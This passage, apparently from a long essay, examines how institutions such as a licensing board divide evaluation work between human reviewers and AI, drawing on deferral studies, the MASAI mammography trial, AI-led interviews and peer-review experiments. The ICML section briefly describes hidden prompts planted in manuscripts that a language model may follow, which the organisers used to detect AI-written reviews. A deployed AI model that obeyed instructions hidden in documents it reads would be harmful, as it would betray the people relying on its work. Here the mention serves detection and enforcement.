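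Training can also change what the AI is good at. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, study a simple model in which a person decides whether to hand over a task and nobody reviews what the AI does. They prove that a person can get much worse results with the most accurate AI than with one designed for the cases it will be given. If people use a flight-booking program for holidays but never for business trips, its designer should improve it on holidays even if it gets worse at business trips. Likewise, nobody would be worse off if the board's AI became less accurate on files it never settles. Greenwood and colleagues also show that finding the best such design is computationally intractable in general, though not in several simpler settings.

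### When to automate, assist or leave people unaided

So far the reviewer's accuracy has been a fixed number, but it may change once she sees the AI's advice or learns which files the AI has already settled. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, account for this without a theory of how people think. They studied yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a statement is true. Let *x* be the AI's calibrated probability that the statement is true, and let *V*(*x*) be the chance that a person who sees *x* judges it correctly. They call *V* a sufficient statistic because a designer who has measured it and knows how often the AI gives each value of *x* needs to know nothing else about people's behaviour to find the best arrangement.

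This assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI's message conveys, not on the message's wording or the basis for it. The rules that follow are simple.

- **Automate** where *V*(*x*) is below max{*x*, 1 − *x*}, which is the AI's own accuracy. If the AI puts the probability at 0.9 and people who see that figure are right only 80% of the time, they are making the decision worse.
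- **Assist** where people do at least as well as the AI and *V* is convex, meaning that it curves upwards. Take two statements to which the AI gives 0.4 and 0.6. Showing the exact figures yields the average of *V*(0.4) and *V*(0.6), while telling people only that the average is 0.5 yields *V*(0.5) for both. Convexity means that the exact figures do at least as well.
- **Withhold or blur the advice** where *V* curves the other way, as it may if a confident figure makes people stop looking for themselves. Where *V* is nearly flat, advice hardly matters and people may as well work unaided.

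A person who weighed all the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI, so the case for automation here rests on the mistakes people make when they use advice.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. They saw OpenAI's GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true, had a link to a Google search, and earned a bonus for every right answer. They were right 73.5% of the time, and GPT-4o alone would have scored 73.3%, but which did better depended on how confident GPT-4o was. When it put the probability at 0.5, which is no better than guessing, people were right 62% of the time. When its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have been right more often if they had followed it.

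The researchers used these results to design several arrangements, registered their plan, and tried five arrangements on about 2,000 new participants that September:

| Arrangement | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI advice | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 72.5% |
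| AI settles confident cases, unaided people decide the rest | 74.7% |
| AI settles confident cases, people see its probability on the rest | 74.9% |

The predictions from July were within 1.6 percentage points of the results for all five. Routing also cut the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20, counting automated statements as zero. Once the AI had settled the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the others made no detectable difference. Supporters of deferral can fairly take this as evidence that the benefit comes from dividing the cases rather than from people and AI working on them together.

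Overconfidence was the main reason people failed to copy the AI when they should have. Of the statements the July participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true. In the radiology study, by contrast, radiologists judged their own skill about right but distrusted the AI. The best arrangement may therefore differ between professionals and the public. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) cites medical work by Dai and Singh (2023) suggesting that AI does best as a first filter for low-risk patients and as a second opinion for high-risk ones. The same work suggests that doctors sometimes do better without AI for patients in between, whose condition is the most uncertain.

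Dividing cases between AI and people may add little when the AI is better. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues projected what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of that summer, replaced GPT-4o and could search the web. People would still receive 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5%. Routing would score 86.7%, compared with 86.4% for Sol alone and 83.0% for people deciding everything with Sol's advice. Nobody has tested this in an experiment, and the projection assumes that people would respond to Sol's figures as they did to GPT-4o's. If the projection is right, a successful deferral rule may gradually become an argument for full automation, at least for tasks as well defined as checking a statement against Wikipedia.

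### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence from real high-stakes evaluation, as opposed to fact-checking for a bonus, is a Swedish trial called Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). The trial recruited women at four sites in southwest Sweden (*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, 2025). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, or to screening with AI support.

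In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University's account of the trial. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so no woman got her result from software alone.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
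|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a 29% rise in cancer detection and a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload. The detection figure comes from the 2025 analysis. According to ecancer, the workload figure dates from the 2023 interim safety results. Two readings per woman is the norm, so a 44% cut leaves a little over one on average. The extra cancers did not come from recalling large numbers of healthy women. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that, among the first 80,033 participants, the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups and the recall rate was 2.2% with AI, compared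 with 2.0% without.

Interval cancers are the harder test. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have done harm, whereas interval cancers are usually dangerous ones that screening missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the margin of error ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues set out to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and did. They did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although some news reports said they had.

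MASAI is strong evidence that a risk score can direct radiologists' time without making screening worse. It is weaker evidence about why detection rose, because women in the AI group got both the routing and the marks on the image, and the trial cannot separate the two effects. A low score also does not rule out cancer. In the comparison of two software versions, more than half of the interval cancers had scores below 10 under either version, and the MASAI rule gives such mammograms a single reader. The trial did not test the licensing board's idea of letting the AI decide 700 files that no person reads. A design closer to MASAI would give clear applications one reviewer and doubtful ones two.

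### When confidence does not reveal the errors

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller gains from routing. The researchers compiled 1,886 questions from nine sources, including expert-level science, long texts, factual searches and conversations in which someone might be lying. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and more than 420 people recruited online also answered them. The researchers excluded one set of factual questions from the routing test because the AI already answered 98.3% of them correctly. They used 40% of the remaining 1,586 questions to calibrate confidence and choose thresholds, and tested the result on the other 952.

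On those 952 questions, the AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority of the human raters was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four questions, more than the AI alone. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

The first reason is that the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect router could have added no more than about nine points. The second is that the router could not find those questions, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The rules therefore left between 93% and 99% of the questions to the AI. This is close to the licensing board's bad case, except that the rules avoided most of the damage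 because they sent so few questions to people.

Xu and colleagues also tried to help people with the questions on which the AI was least confident. In "top-2 assistance", people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy on the 122 such test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 points when the AI's answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been chance.

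In "subtask delegation", the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones, gave people the ones it was unsure about, and assembled the final answer. Accuracy rose by 10 points on factual searches and 25 on long texts, fell by nearly 42 on graduate-level science questions, and did not change on deception. When the task was to judge whether an AI was misleading someone in a conversation about gardening, the subtasks were about gardening, so nobody had to consider whether the advice was honest. Across all 952 questions, neither method raised overall accuracy above 69.3%.

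The case for deferral could still hold despite these results, because the raters were laypeople and a board's reviewers should know more than the public about licensing. But the results show that the licensing example depends on two strong assumptions, that people are ten points better than the AI on the unclear files and that the AI's confidence identifies those files perfectly. A board can check both assumptions on old cases before it lets the AI decide any new ones, and if either is false, it should not expect routing to help.

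### Nobody read the automated files

The licensing board owes its applicants more than accuracy. In the example, the AI gets 21 of the 700 clear cases wrong. Reviewers would have got 91 wrong, so automation means 70 fewer mistakes that affect applicants or their future clients. But no person looked at the file in any of the 21 cases. A refused applicant who asks why can learn only that the AI was 97% confident. The errors also go unnoticed because the rule sends reviewers only the cases in which the AI is unsure. If the AI confidently misreads every diploma from one university, no reviewer will see the pattern.

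Afroogh and colleagues favour matching tasks to machines but accept this objection. They would let AI work alone on simple, low-risk tasks, but want human oversight of high-risk tasks, however simple, so that someone is accountable. Their example is dispensing medicine, where mistakes are rare but may be grave. Refusing someone a licence to practise is similarly high-risk, even when the decision looks obvious.

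Defenders of deferral reply that a named official can answer for the rule. She can tell an appeal tribunal or a parliamentary committee why the board chose that threshold, how many errors it expected, how it weighed wrongful refusals against wrongful grants, and what sampled checks of the automated files have found. A board whose officials spend five minutes on each file before signing it may have nobody who can explain its decisions as fully.

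The reply works for complaints about the rule, but it does not yet help the man whose diploma the AI misread, because the official cannot defend a judgement about him that no person has made. The board could let the AI grant licences but send every proposed refusal to a reviewer. That would protect applicants, though it would take some of the reviewers' time. It would also leave the public exposed to unfit practitioners whom no person had examined, and a client who does not know that software granted the licence is unlikely to appeal. If the board automates refusals, it has to give anyone who objects a prompt review by a person who can reverse the decision, and keep enough reviewers free to do this.

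## The case for dividing the work within each case

Supporters of partnership want the board to divide the work on each application instead of dividing the applications between reviewers and the AI. The AI would gather documents, check facts and challenge the reviewer's reasoning, and the reviewer would make the judgements that the board may have to defend. If a person had judged the application of the man with the misread diploma, somebody could now answer his complaint.

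A single evaluation contains many small tasks. Comparing the dates on forty documents is dull work that people do badly, and anyone can check the result. Deciding whether a conviction at nineteen should still count at forty takes judgement, and the applicant can reasonably expect a person to have thought about it. A deferral rule ignores this difference because it gives the whole file to either the AI or a person, even though an easy-looking file may contain one hard question and a hard file is mostly routine.

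In its pure form, partnership also requires the reviewer to find the answer herself from material the AI supplies, whereas an AI adviser gives her an answer she can simply copy. Partnership should give her more time for judgement, too. If the board allows 54 minutes for each application and routine checks take 35 of them, having the AI do the checks gives her 54 minutes for judgement instead of 19, as long as she doesn't have to redo them.

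### One application, step by step

Take an applicant who trained abroad, has a conviction for theft from his youth and has since worked for twenty years without complaint. The board could divide the work like this:

| Step | The AI | The reviewer | What passes to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect evidence | Requests missing documents and asks the applicant standard questions | Decides whether the file needs anything else, and phones the college | The original documents and a full record of the answers |
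| Check facts | Compares names, dates and public registers | Resolves every mismatch and rechecks a sample of the matches | A list of facts, each linked to its source, with doubtful ones marked |
| Apply criteria | Applies fixed rules, such as a minimum of 500 supervised hours | Applies criteria that need interpretation, such as whether foreign training is equivalent | A finding on each criterion |
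| Weigh | Argues against the reviewer's provisional view | Decides how much the conviction counts against twenty good years | A settled view with reasons |
| Decide | Nothing | Grants or refuses the licence | A signed decision |
| Give reasons | Checks that the letter covers every criterion and cites the right documents | Writes the reasons and answers objections | A letter that the applicant can challenge |

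The hard part is deciding which tasks to give to people and which to AI. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose a rule for accountants. They divide accounting work into acquiring data, analysing it, forming a judgement and communicating it, and at each stage they separate information-intensive tasks from evaluative ones. A task is information-intensive if the assumptions are already fixed and someone can check the result by tracing it to a source or recalculating it. It is evaluative if accepting the result means choosing between defensible assumptions, weighing rival interpretations or deciding whether to believe a source.

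An institution can't just give the early stages to the AI and the late ones to people, because a single stage can include both information-intensive and evaluative work. Suppose an auditor is considering whether a company can stay in business. While collecting evidence, the auditor may need to extract the amount and conditions of a signed loan, which is information-intensive, and decide whether a manager's email is credible evidence of new financing, which is evaluative. At the judgement stage, comparing a figure with an approved threshold is only checking. The licensing board's AI could likewise read the name of a defunct college off a diploma, but a person should decide whether a letter from its former dean proves that the applicant graduated.

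Under the protocol that goes with this rule, the accountant first records her own estimate. She then sees the AI's output, with a source for each claim, and checks its evidence and reasoning. Finally, she writes and signs a conclusion that explains which advice she accepted and which she rejected. On the most evaluative tasks, she leads and the AI argues against her conclusion. A task that mixes both kinds of demand and can't be split stays under human control. The AI may not set the acceptable range for a valuation and also certify that its own figure falls within it.

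Huang and colleagues call this division of labour a set of "untested allocation hypotheses". They require a professional's signature because someone must be responsible, and don't claim that it makes the conclusions more accurate. They also warn that the protocol's burdens could outweigh its benefits. So far they have tested the sorting rule on a small scale, with two coders applying it to 20 invented cases. The coders agreed on the stage of all 20 and the kind of demand in 18, but they jointly placed only 12 squarely on one side of the line between information and evaluation. Real files are messier than invented ones, so a board should expect to disagree about how to classify many of its tasks.

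### Letting AI conduct the interview

The best evidence that AI can take over one step of a decision comes from call-centre recruitment in the Philippines. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, which hires customer-service staff for large American and European companies. From March to June 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 40,103 applications to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter. Another 13,396 applicants could choose between the two.

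The human and AI interviewers used the same guide of up to 14 topics and could adapt their follow-up questions. Applicants in the AI group heard at the start that they were talking to an AI and that a human recruiter would make the decision. Everyone who completed the interview then took a language and reasoning test. A recruiter reviewed the recording, transcript and test results, scored the interview and decided whether to offer the applicant a job.

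Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of the applicants assigned to the AI and 8.70% of those assigned to a person, a relative increase of 12%. The share of all applicants who started work was 18% higher in the AI group, and the share who were still employed a month later was 17% higher. Much of these two increases follows from the extra offers. But among applicants who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were also 6% more likely to be employed after a month, when they should have been less likely if recruiters had merely lowered their standards. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of those hired.

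They attribute the gains to what they call "controlled variance". Human recruiters conduct the same interview in different ways, so some of the differences between transcripts come from the recruiter and not the applicant. The AI was more consistent but still responded to what each applicant said. If this is right, the AI reduced noise in the evidence and left the judgement to people. Of the recruiters surveyed, 61% had predicted that the AI would make interviews worse. Some applicants (5%) ended the call because they did not want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected 7% of the interviews.

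However, recruiters in the human group judged interviews they had conducted themselves, while those in the AI group judged interviews conducted by the AI. Some of the gain may therefore come from separating the interviewer from the judge, which a firm could also do with two people. It is also unknown how the rejected applicants, more than 90% of the total, would have performed. Jabarian, who took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study, cautions in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that voice AI is probably best suited to high-volume, structured roles.

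It is also unclear how much recruiter time the division saved. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI-led interviews as their own, understandably, since they had been present at their own. But the AI had also saved them a conversation of up to 20 minutes.

### A medical AI that takes the history

Google researchers have tried a similar division in medicine. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a system called g-AMIE, which questions patients by text chat. A separate component checks every message and removes anything that amounts to a diagnosis or advice for that patient. After the conversation, the system writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A supervising physician reads both alongside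 the full transcript, edits them as needed, and either sends the message or arranges to follow up with the patient directly. The physician need not be present for the conversation but remains accountable for the decision.

The patient therefore gets no medical advice that a physician has not approved. But the note contains a proposed diagnosis and treatment plan, so the AI has made a first attempt at weighing the evidence as well as collecting it. In this respect g-AMIE is closer to Nevada's draft rulings than to the job interviews, where recruiters received applicants' answers and had to assess those answers themselves.

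The researchers compared g-AMIE with two groups of clinicians in 60 simulated consultations with actors as patients. One group was made up of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and the other of primary care physicians with less than five years of independent practice. Both groups worked under the same ban on giving advice and sent their notes to a supervising physician. Independent physicians rated g-AMIE above both groups for the quality of its questioning and its proposed diagnoses and plans. The decisions made after supervision were also better with g-AMIE. Supervision took less time than physicians had needed for complete consultations in earlier research.

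The clinicians were at a disadvantage, though, because they were following rules the researchers had designed with an AI in mind. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates the clinicians. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the physicians on many measures, possibly because they were more used to this kind of restricted interview. The arrangement can work in a simulation, but the study doesn't show that g-AMIE takes a better history than a doctor working normally.

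### Whoever gathers the evidence shapes the judgement

Critics of human-AI partnership can object that who signs the decision matters less than what is in the file. A reviewer can judge only what she receives, so an AI that asks the questions and writes the summary has influenced the result before she begins.

The hiring experiment supports this objection. Because Jabarian and Henkel assigned applicants at random, the two groups should have been about equally employable. Yet recruiters gave higher interview scores to the applicants the AI had interviewed and offered more of them jobs. Changing the interviewer changed the recruiters' decisions even though they kept all their authority. They seem to have partly adjusted for the change by giving less weight to scores from AI-led interviews and more to the language test.

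In that case the influence appears to have been for the better, but it won't necessarily be in others. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, notes that a fluent conversation can reward a style of speaking unrelated to the job.

Summaries are riskier because the reader can't see what is missing. One of g-AMIE's notes did not mention that the patient might need hospital care. A physician who spots a wrong statement can correct it, but to spot an omission she has to think of the missing point herself or find it in the transcript. Summaries written by people carry this risk too, as with the one the minister relied on in *Tickner*.

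Arous, Kennard and colleagues (2026), in *Hands-Off or Hands-On?*, discussed the problem with 27 area chairs, the senior scientists who oversee peer reviews at conferences. They showed the chairs a mock-up of a tool that would group the reviewers' arguments by agreement and disagreement. The tool kept the reviewers' original wording because colleagues with experience of the job feared that a model would invent things if it paraphrased. Quoting reduces that risk, but a selection of accurate quotations can still mislead. The area chairs were cautiously interested in AI help but worried about bias, misinterpretation and overreliance.

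Supporters of partnership have a partial answer. The board can write the AI's questions itself, give reviewers the original documents, and have someone regularly read complete files to see what the AI left out. In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) suggest a further safeguard for scientific research that would also suit a licensing board. Verification debt is their term for the checking still to be done when people build on an AI's contribution before examining it. If the AI reports that a college was accredited and the reviewer relies on this to decide that the training was equivalent, an error about the accreditation carries over into the reviewer's decision. Before a consequential decision, they would require an accountable person either to confirm that someone has checked the claims it rests on or to accept explicitly that nobody has.

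These safeguards take time. A reviewer who rereads everything regains control of the evidence but loses the extra 35 minutes that justified dividing the work. Partnership therefore works best where checking a result is much quicker than producing it, as with a date or a register entry. It is much less attractive for a summary of a 700-page submission, because she may have to read the whole submission to find out whether the summary is fair.

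### Letting AI challenge the reviewer

The AI can have less control over the evidence if it is used only after the reviewer has studied the case. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, tried this for its 2025 meeting. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which read each manuscript and the review that a scientist had just submitted, then looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. If a reviewer wrote only that a paper was "not novel", the system might ask which earlier work she had in mind.

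The designers restricted the system's role. They did not give it the reviewer's scores or design it to suggest new objections. Only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it. A series of language models drafted, merged and criticised the comments, and the system posted them only if they passed automated tests. Processing each review took about a minute and cost about 50 cents.

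Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews for feedback. The system posted comments on 18,946 of them and skipped most of the others because they were already good. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, while reviewers in the control group revised 9.4% of theirs. Reviewers revised at least 22% of all the reviews selected for feedback, including those that received no comments. The researchers counted 12,222 suggestions that reviewers adopted. Other researchers, who did not know which version was which, found the revised reviews clearer and more informative than the originals.

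Clearer reviews are valuable in themselves, because an author can answer a specific objection but can do little with "not novel". However, the trial did not measure whether the conference accepted better papers, and there is no agreed list of papers that deserved acceptance. The feedback also led to longer discussions between reviewers and authors and made reviewers more likely to change their scores afterwards, although the system had no access to scores. Thakkar and colleagues plausibly interpret this as a sign of greater engagement, but the trial can't show whether the new scores were more accurate.

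### Checkpoints for judgement ownership

At ICLR it was fairly clear whose objections the reviews contained, because reviewers had to submit them before the system commented. That is harder to establish when the AI has supplied the ideas. Ye does not think it matters much where an idea came from. In Ye's view, a reviewer may use a model's criticism if she has assessed it independently, agrees with it and can defend it from her own understanding of the paper. A complete log of her exchanges with the model would show how the criticism arose, but not whether she had met those conditions.

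Ye therefore proposes judgement ownership checkpoints, for which the institution lists in advance the judgements that a named person must own. In peer review, these could be the assessment of novelty, the identification of weaknesses and the final recommendation. Spelling corrections would not need an owner. For the licensing board, the list might include whether foreign training is equivalent and how much an old conviction counts.

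The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) shows how hard this is to enforce. According to Ye, its 2026 policy had two tracks. The strict one banned the use of language models in reviewing. The permissive one let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but limited how far they could delegate the critical assessment or the writing of the review. ICML later reported that it had looked for breaches of the strict policy by using hidden prompts, which are instructions that a human reader will normally overlook but a language model may follow. Traces of such a prompt in a review suggest that someone gave the manuscript to a model. The organisers then rejected hundreds of submissions without a full assessment, in connection with reviews that appeared to break the rule.

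The detection method can help enforce a ban on AI use, but it can't show whether anyone took responsibility for the review. Ye compares two reviewers. One used AI only to polish her wording, which would have broken the strict rule. The other submitted objections he couldn't defend, and he would probably have escaped detection if he had described the paper to the model without uploading the manuscript.

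Ye also worries that penalties teach people to hide what they do, and cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists kept quiet about using AI because colleagues might think them lazy. If reviewers do the same, the conference can't learn which uses improve reviews and which replace the reviewer's judgement.

Still, ICML had a practical reason to police use. A ban is clear, and organisers can enforce it across thousands of reviews, whereas nobody has an easy test for ownership. The closest thing to a test may be asking reviewers to defend their objections. When authors reply to a review, a reviewer who can't defend an objection has to withdraw it, evade the question or get a model to write the answer. A conference could ask a small random sample of reviewers to discuss their objections in a live call, and a licensing board could do the same with its refusals. This would take some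 time, but much less than auditing every file.

### When less interaction works better

Partnership seems to imply that people and AI should work closely together, and four medical studies cast doubt on that. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, in *Five Degrees of Separation* (2025), asked clinicians to diagnose real past cases from knee scans, heart tracings, spine X-rays and endoscopy videos. They compared the accuracy of several arrangements:

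| Arrangement | Knee MRI | Heart tracings | Spine X-rays | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Person sees the AI's advice with the case | 84% | 82% | not tested | not tested |
| Person judges first, then sees the advice | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| A second person decides if the AI disagrees with the first | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

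Cabitza and colleagues use the term "displacement" for the arrangement in the last row. The first clinician gives a diagnosis and never sees the AI's. If the two diagnoses agree, the diagnosis stands. If they don't, a second clinician diagnoses the case without knowing about the disagreement, and that diagnosis is final.

A little arithmetic shows why this can work. Write *H* for the accuracy of one clinician and *A* for the accuracy of the AI, and assume a yes-or-no diagnosis on which everyone makes mistakes independently. The final answer is right if the first clinician and the AI are both right, or if exactly one of them is right and the second clinician is also right:

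*HA* + (1 − *H*)*AH* + *H*(1 − *A*)*H*

For the knee scans, *H* is 0.76 and *A* is 0.80, which gives 0.608 + 0.146 + 0.116 = 0.87, the same as the observed figure. On the heart tracings, clinicians working alone were right only 54% of the time, so asking a second clinician added little. Seeing the AI's advice helped them much more.

The evidence for displacement is weaker than "best in three studies out of four" suggests. The researchers only simulated displacement, by combining diagnoses that clinicians had already given. They tested ordinary AI advice in only two of the studies, and it did slightly worse than displacement in one and much better in the other. On the spine X-rays, displacement was not reliably better than judging first and then seeing the advice. The studies took place in a laboratory, and participants diagnosed whole cases, so the studies did not test dividing a case into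 steps. They do show that an institution shouldn't assume more contact between reviewer and AI improves decisions.

The licensing board could try displacement on the parts of a case it has reserved for people, using the AI only to trigger a second opinion. If it did so for whole applications, the invented accuracy figures from the deferral example would give about 943 correct decisions in 1,000, compared with 919 under the deferral rule. But reviewers would have to do about 1,220 readings instead of 300. With 900 hours available, they would have 44 minutes for each reading instead of three hours, and might be less accurate as a result. They might also make the same mistakes as each other, in which case the second reading would help less. In return, every decision would match a judgement that some person had reached without seeing the AI's answer. The board would also have to tell reviewers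 when a colleague had reached a different conclusion, or they would never learn from their mistakes.

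## The case for making the institution answer for the whole system

In all three arrangements so far, the reviewer works under conditions that somebody else set. The board's managers chose the software, the confidence threshold and the 54 minutes allowed for each application, and the reviewer who signs a bad refusal controlled none of them. On the fourth view, the institution should answer for how these choices work together, no matter who decides the individual cases.

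Ben Green (2021) makes this case for public agencies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid decisions made by software alone, others stress that staff may reject its advice, and the strictest require "meaningful" human involvement. He thinks nearly all of them assume that people can provide this oversight.

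Green's argument starts by denying this. He reads the experiments on people using algorithms as evidence that they can't reliably tell when to override one. Tight schedules and many cases make it harder, a point he was still making in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Reviewers do sometimes help, as the emergency physicians who treated bleeding patients clearly did, but Green needs only the weaker claim that an agency may not assume its reviewers will catch the errors.

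He then argues that requiring human oversight leads agencies to accept flawed tools. Suppose officials think a fraud score is too inaccurate to decide claims by itself. If a caseworker has to review it, the score seems safe to use, so the agency buys it and nobody has to fix it. But if the caseworker can't reliably spot the bad scores, the agency has a false sense of security. This step of the argument is harder to prove because it depends on what agencies would have done without the oversight rule, which a survey of policies can't show.

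The rule also shifts blame onto front-line staff. Officially, the caseworker made the decision, so the vendor and the agency's leaders can treat a wrong refusal as her mistake. Green would reduce the blame on staff without absolving them.

He concludes that the burden of proof belongs with the institution, and that it has to meet this burden before it uses the tool.

### Two stages before anyone uses the tool

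In the first stage of Green's proposal, the agency justifies both the algorithm and the planned human oversight. To justify the algorithm, it has to consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Checking that an applicant has 500 supervised hours requires almost no discretion, whereas weighing an old conviction requires a lot. Under the proposal, an agency can't excuse an untrustworthy algorithm by promising that somebody will check its output, because Green doubts that such checks work.

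The agency needs empirical evidence that its oversight works. The licensing board could test its reviewers on 200 old files for which it knows the right decision, having them work at their usual pace with AI recommendations that are wrong in 40 files. Suppose the reviewers correct 12 of the 40 errors but also overturn 16 of the 160 correct recommendations. The board would then get 156 files right with human oversight, compared with 160 if it had followed the AI alone. These numbers are invented, but without such a test the board can't know whether its reviewers improve its decisions.

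The board should repeat its test some months later, because one test at the start may not be enough. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that people given direct answers relied on them more over time and then missed even obvious errors. Spatola recommends testing whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure.

In the second stage, the agency submits its justification to democratic public review and may not adopt the algorithm without approval. The review is a forum in Bovens's sense, and it can reject the algorithm before the agency commits to it. Once an agency has signed a contract and reassigned its staff, it is harder to reverse course in response to a critical report.

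However, the evidence about reviewers supports requiring public approval only if we also accept that a public body owes the public a say in how it judges people. The public can also be wrong, as it was about Flint's water pipes. And a private employer has no electorate, so a regulator or a compulsory audit would have to replace the vote.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its title from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

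Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. No indicator showed that maintenance staff had left other valves closed two days earlier. Management had known for weeks about the clogging that started the trouble. A front-page headline still blamed "human error". The presidential commission criticised the design of the control room, but wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor.

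Thirty years later, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automation. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning came back whenever a pilot lowered the nose, so the right action seemed to trigger it. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

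Elish attributes this partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. No certificate covers a failure in the handover itself, so the pilot is the only component left to blame. If the licensing board tested the AI's accuracy on old files but never tested reviewers using the AI, every joint failure would likewise look like the reviewer's mistake.

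Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that crumple zones are most likely just after a highly publicised accident in which the operator could see that something was wrong and the machine had worked as its designers intended.

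Her evidence is a few case histories and their press coverage, so it can't show how often this happens. She also grants that automation has made flying much safer. Mistakes in high-stakes evaluation are less visible than the disasters she studies. A wrongly refused licence gets no press coverage, and the pattern behind a thousand wrong refusals may take years to appear, so the reviewer and everyone else involved may escape blame for a long time.

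### Blaming the reviewer or the software

An institution under pressure can also choose whom to blame. Green says that oversight rules let agencies promote an algorithm as an improvement on human judgement and then, when critics attack it, reply that people make the decisions. His examples are Austria, where the employment service scored jobseekers' prospects, and Detroit, where the police used facial recognition.

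Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, describes the human scapegoat and the autonomous machine as "two settings on one switch". Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, while Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, says that employers make the choice. These cases show that both excuses are available, but they involve different companies and different claims, so they don't show that one institution has alternated between the two.

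For example, the licensing board might tell a refused applicant that an experienced reviewer considered her case, and tell a parliamentary committee that a software update explained the rise in refusals. Both statements could be true, but neither the applicant nor the committee would have found anyone who accepts responsibility for the refusal.

Employers in New York City have a financial reason to stress the human role. The city requires bias audits of hiring tools only if they "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) quotes an auditing firm's co-founder as saying that many employers claim to be exempt because their tool doesn't entirely replace human judgement. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* advises that employers are outside the law if human managers play the predominant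 role. A nominal reviewer can therefore let a firm avoid examining the tool, which is close to what Green feared.

### Duties and the people who hold them

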